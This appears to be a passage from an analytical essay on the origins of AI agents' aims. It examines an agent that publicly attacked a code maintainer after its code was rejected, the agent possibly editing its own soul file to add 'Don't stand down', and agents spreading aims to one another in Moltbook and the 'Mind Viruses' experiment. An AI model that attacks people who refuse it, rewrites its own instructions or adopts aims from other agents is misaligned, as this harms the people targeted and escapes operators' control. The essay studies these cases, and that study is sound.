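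The attack is harder to explain. The operator denies ordering it or reading it before publication, but had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". A blog post about the rejection was therefore close to an assigned task, but the instructions don't explain why the post attacked a person.

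The attack was also brief. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says it took one or two hours of a 59-hour stretch of activity. The agent made no other attacks, and it seems to have made this one to get its code accepted. The attack looks more like an unexpected step in the assigned project than a new long-running aim.

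### Reading the soul file

Much of Rathbun's soul file adapts OpenClaw's default. The table compares the file's most relevant lines with the default's opening and "core truths". The default's text comes from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* and from *soul.rs* in RustyClaw, a similar program, which preserves an older wording. The last column is a judgment, since nobody has asked readers to predict the agent's behavior from the file.

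| Rathbun's file | Default file | Effect on predicting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Don't stand down if you're right, or let humans or AI bully you | No counterpart | Makes it much more predictable |
| You're important and a "scientific programming God" | You're becoming someone | Makes it more predictable |
| Have strong opinions and commit to a take | Have opinions | Makes it slightly more predictable |
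| Champion free speech | No counterpart | Supports publishing, but not attacking anyone |
| Figure things out before asking | Almost the same | Little difference from the default |
| Don't be an asshole; prefer charm to cruelty | No counterpart | Makes it less predictable |
| Brevity is mandatory | No counterpart | Makes a post of 1,100 words less predictable |

The line about not standing down matters most because it describes a dispute in which the agent believes it is right and a human is blocking it. It also encourages the agent to treat a refusal as bullying. The default file includes a warning to be careful with anything public, which Rathbun's file lacks. If the default already included that warning when the operator set up the agent, someone or something removed it.

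Before the soul file was public, Shambaugh imagined one that described a scientific coding specialist and kept the default advice to be helpful, have opinions and be resourceful. He showed how even that file could lead to the attack. When the real file appeared, he found it easy to see how its stronger language had led there. Both explanations are plausible, which makes it hard to tell afterward where the aim came from. The lines that set Rathbun's file apart made no difference if the default text would have led to the same post.

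A fairer test would give each reader one file, which could be Rathbun's, the default or one of the soul files by Wilson and colleagues, such as Contrarian. All readers would also learn that the agent writes scientific software, keeps a blog and has just had its code rejected because the agent is an AI. They would then predict its next actions. The test would have to exclude anyone who already knew the story and any language model trained on accounts of it. I expect Rathbun's file to lead more readers to predict a public attack than the default would, but perhaps no more than Contrarian would.

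### Who wrote the file, and whether anyone ordered the attack

The agent could edit its own soul file, so some of these lines may not be seed text. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or changed, and mentions that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh points out that "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelled "1st ammendment" look like a person's typing. The second error is in the free-speech line, so a human probably wrote it. "Don't stand down", the line that best predicts the attack, is more likely to have been added by the agent.

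Another candidate is the line about calling things out, which includes "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." Here "I" is the agent and "you" is the user, but elsewhere in the file "you" means the agent. An agent rewriting its instructions in its own voice could easily have made this switch.

A human may have written a line that the agent itself typed into its soul file. OpenClaw's documentation offers a prompt that users can paste in to make an agent rewrite this file. One item in the prompt calls for strong opinions, tells the agent to stop hedging with "it depends", and ends with "commit to a take". Rathbun's file has almost the same wording. It is unclear whether the prompt was available before the attack, but if the operator used it, the agent edited the file on request and took the words from OpenClaw.

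If the agent added "Don't stand down" after reading Moltbook, the file in use that day could imply the attack even though the seed text did not. A dated history of the file would show when the line was added and by whom. Shambaugh asked for one, but the operator shared only one version. The agent can't settle the question either. In a post about its configuration, it wrote of the soul file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

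Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without an order or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an agent. In the first case, he thinks the operator probably wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others.

His best evidence for autonomy is the activity record. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could have ordered the attack with a single message. The operator is anonymous, had reason to play down any involvement, and has released no record of the messages. Willison thinks the attack looks like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but notes that prompting one to do it would be trivial. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls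 Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator came forward, concluded that there was no way of knowing.

It is also unclear which model wrote the post, since the operator switched the agent among models from several companies and the published account doesn't identify the one used. Some models might attack a maintainer with the default file, while others might refuse even with Rathbun's.

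### The lobster religion

Moltbook's inventions raise the same problem on a larger scale. The best known is Crustafarianism, a religion with five tenets, a lobster god and an account of consciousness as molting. Its theme is easy to trace to the setting. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* recounts that OpenClaw began as a lobster-themed assistant called Clawdbot and was then renamed Moltbot.

It is less clear who had the idea of a religion. The founding post appeared on January 29, 2026, the day after Moltbook opened, and announced that 63 seats for prophets remained. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the founding agent's user says the events happened "while I slept". The article nevertheless suggests that a human may have helped, because agents on the site founded many small religions but rarely kept them going.

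*Let There Be Claws* (2026) suggests that the agents' religious language came from templates shaped by their prompts, from coordination among agents, or from both. The religion was also small. *Agents in the Wild* counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers, about 0.2 percent of the agents it covered.

Astral Codex Ten proposes asking whether inventions such as a religion on Moltbook affect what agents do elsewhere. If a religion forbade agents to use their tools on the Sabbath, and they stopped using them in their ordinary work that day, that would be good evidence of an aim that organizes their actions. Without such effects, the religion may be a recurring topic rather than a project.

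### How much did humans prompt?

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous behavior by the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a schedule, often every four hours or so, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. For each account, he calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the times between posts / average time between posts

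He classed values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were in the first group, 54.8 percent were in the second and the rest were in between. He then looked for the first account to post about each of six popular subjects, and compared how common each subject was before and after a 44-hour shutdown of the site.

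| Subject | Timing of first account | Decline after shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humanity | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

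None of the six clearly began with an autonomous account, which is a good reason to doubt the early stories of spontaneous invention. But irregular timing doesn't prove that a human was involved. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours, posts on four wakings in a row, posts nothing on the next nine, and then posts again. The times between its posts are 4, 4, 4 and 40 hours, which gives a CoV of about 1.2. The agent would count as human-influenced even though nobody had prompted it.

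The shutdown doesn't settle the matter. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing dominated the first six hours after the site reopened, because every agent needed a person to log it in again. Elsewhere he says that autonomous accounts rose over the following days because they needed no manual setup and returned before the human operators did. These explanations can't both be right. The declines are also weak evidence of human authorship, since "my human", which he attributes to the platform, fell more than Crustafarianism did.

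Even that attribution is uncertain, because the phrase in Moltbook's instruction file is similar to wording Szczesny found in OpenClaw's own templates. Comparing agents that received only one of the two sources would show which had more influence.

The study found irregular timing in 54 percent of the accounts that it could classify. Shambaugh cites this figure as an estimate of how much of Moltbook's activity came from humans posing as bots, but an account with irregular timing may belong to a real agent that someone occasionally prompts. Li notes that a security flaw let people post as any agent, so even a complete record of the site might not show who wrote a given post.

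### Aims that agents pass on

Some Moltbook agents seem to have acquired interests from other agents. Astral Codex Ten describes AI-Noon, an agent that reminds its user of Islamic prayer times and writes like a Muslim jurist. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, took up AI-Noon's discussion of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, and began mentioning it everywhere. The blog's guess is that a messaging app had put AI-Noon's words permanently into Eudaemon_0's prompt. Eudaemon_0 also campaigned for private messaging between agents, but its user had built the app it recommended, so that aim probably came from the user.

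Experiments give firmer evidence. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) put six agents on a shared coding job for 30 turns each. One agent could only send messages, and its prompt gave it a belief and a drive to spread that belief. The other five agents' prompts described only their role as coding agents, their tools and their colleagues.

In one example, the first agent wrote to the others about protecting whales. They discussed the subject, set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memory files. Nothing in the five coding agents' prompts implied work on whales. The aim came from the first agent's message, and that agent's own aim came from a prompt that the researchers had developed. The project lasted only a short time, but the memory files could have carried it into later sessions.

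A persona and task can also keep an agent from adopting an aim that is spreading among other agents. Agents with no task or identity were more susceptible, and a brief warning in the prompt stopped nearly all spread. Spread also depended on the model. A belief in AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

To find prompts that spread well, the researchers had a language model write variations and kept the most successful. Consciousness, persistence and resonance recurred in these prompts, largely regardless of the belief. The similarity to Moltbook's religions suggests that models may supply some of the religious content themselves, much as Claude kept building the Game of Life when it had no persona. But Kimi K2.5 alone wrote the variations for the coding teams, so some of these themes may be specific to that model.

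Influence between agents may be much weaker outside such experiments. In a separate study, Li and colleagues found little sign that Moltbook agents learned from one another, and no shared points of reference that lasted. An agent built to persuade five colleagues is a much stronger influence than one post among thousands.

### Sorting the candidates

The table gives the most likely source of each candidate, including two from earlier experiments, and the evidence that would change the classification.

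| Candidate | Most likely source | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Rathbun's attack | Soul file and instruction to blog, so probably implied | An order from the operator, or equally frequent attacks under the default file |
| Founding of Crustafarianism | A human, with a theme from the setting | Full logs with no human prompt behind the founding post |
| Eudaemon_0's messaging campaign | Its user | Posts showing that the campaign came before the app |
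| Eudaemon_0's interest in *ikhlas* | Another agent | An earlier mention in its persona file or its user's messages |
| Whale project | Another agent, and ultimately the researchers | The same project in teams without the first agent |
| Café collaboration frameworks | Scripted events | The same proposals in runs without those events |
| Desert agents' rules against self-deception | The model or the reflection instructions | Rules that appear only with certain personas |

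The whale project is the best-supported case, because the researchers controlled what each agent received. Most of the other cases are missing evidence from private logs, which only an operator or a platform could release.

Researchers could still turn Rathbun's case into an experiment by building a private copy of a software project, giving agents the operator's instructions and having a scripted maintainer reject their code. Some agents would have Rathbun's soul file, some the same file without "Don't stand down", and some the default file. Researchers would test several models and run each many times. Another group would have Rathbun's file but no instruction to blog. If attacks were common only with the full file, the line "Don't stand down" would explain much of the behavior. If they were about as common with the default file, the model or the situation would be the better explanation.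 If they appeared in one run out of hundreds, regardless of the file, the original attack would look like either a rare accident or the result of an undisclosed order.
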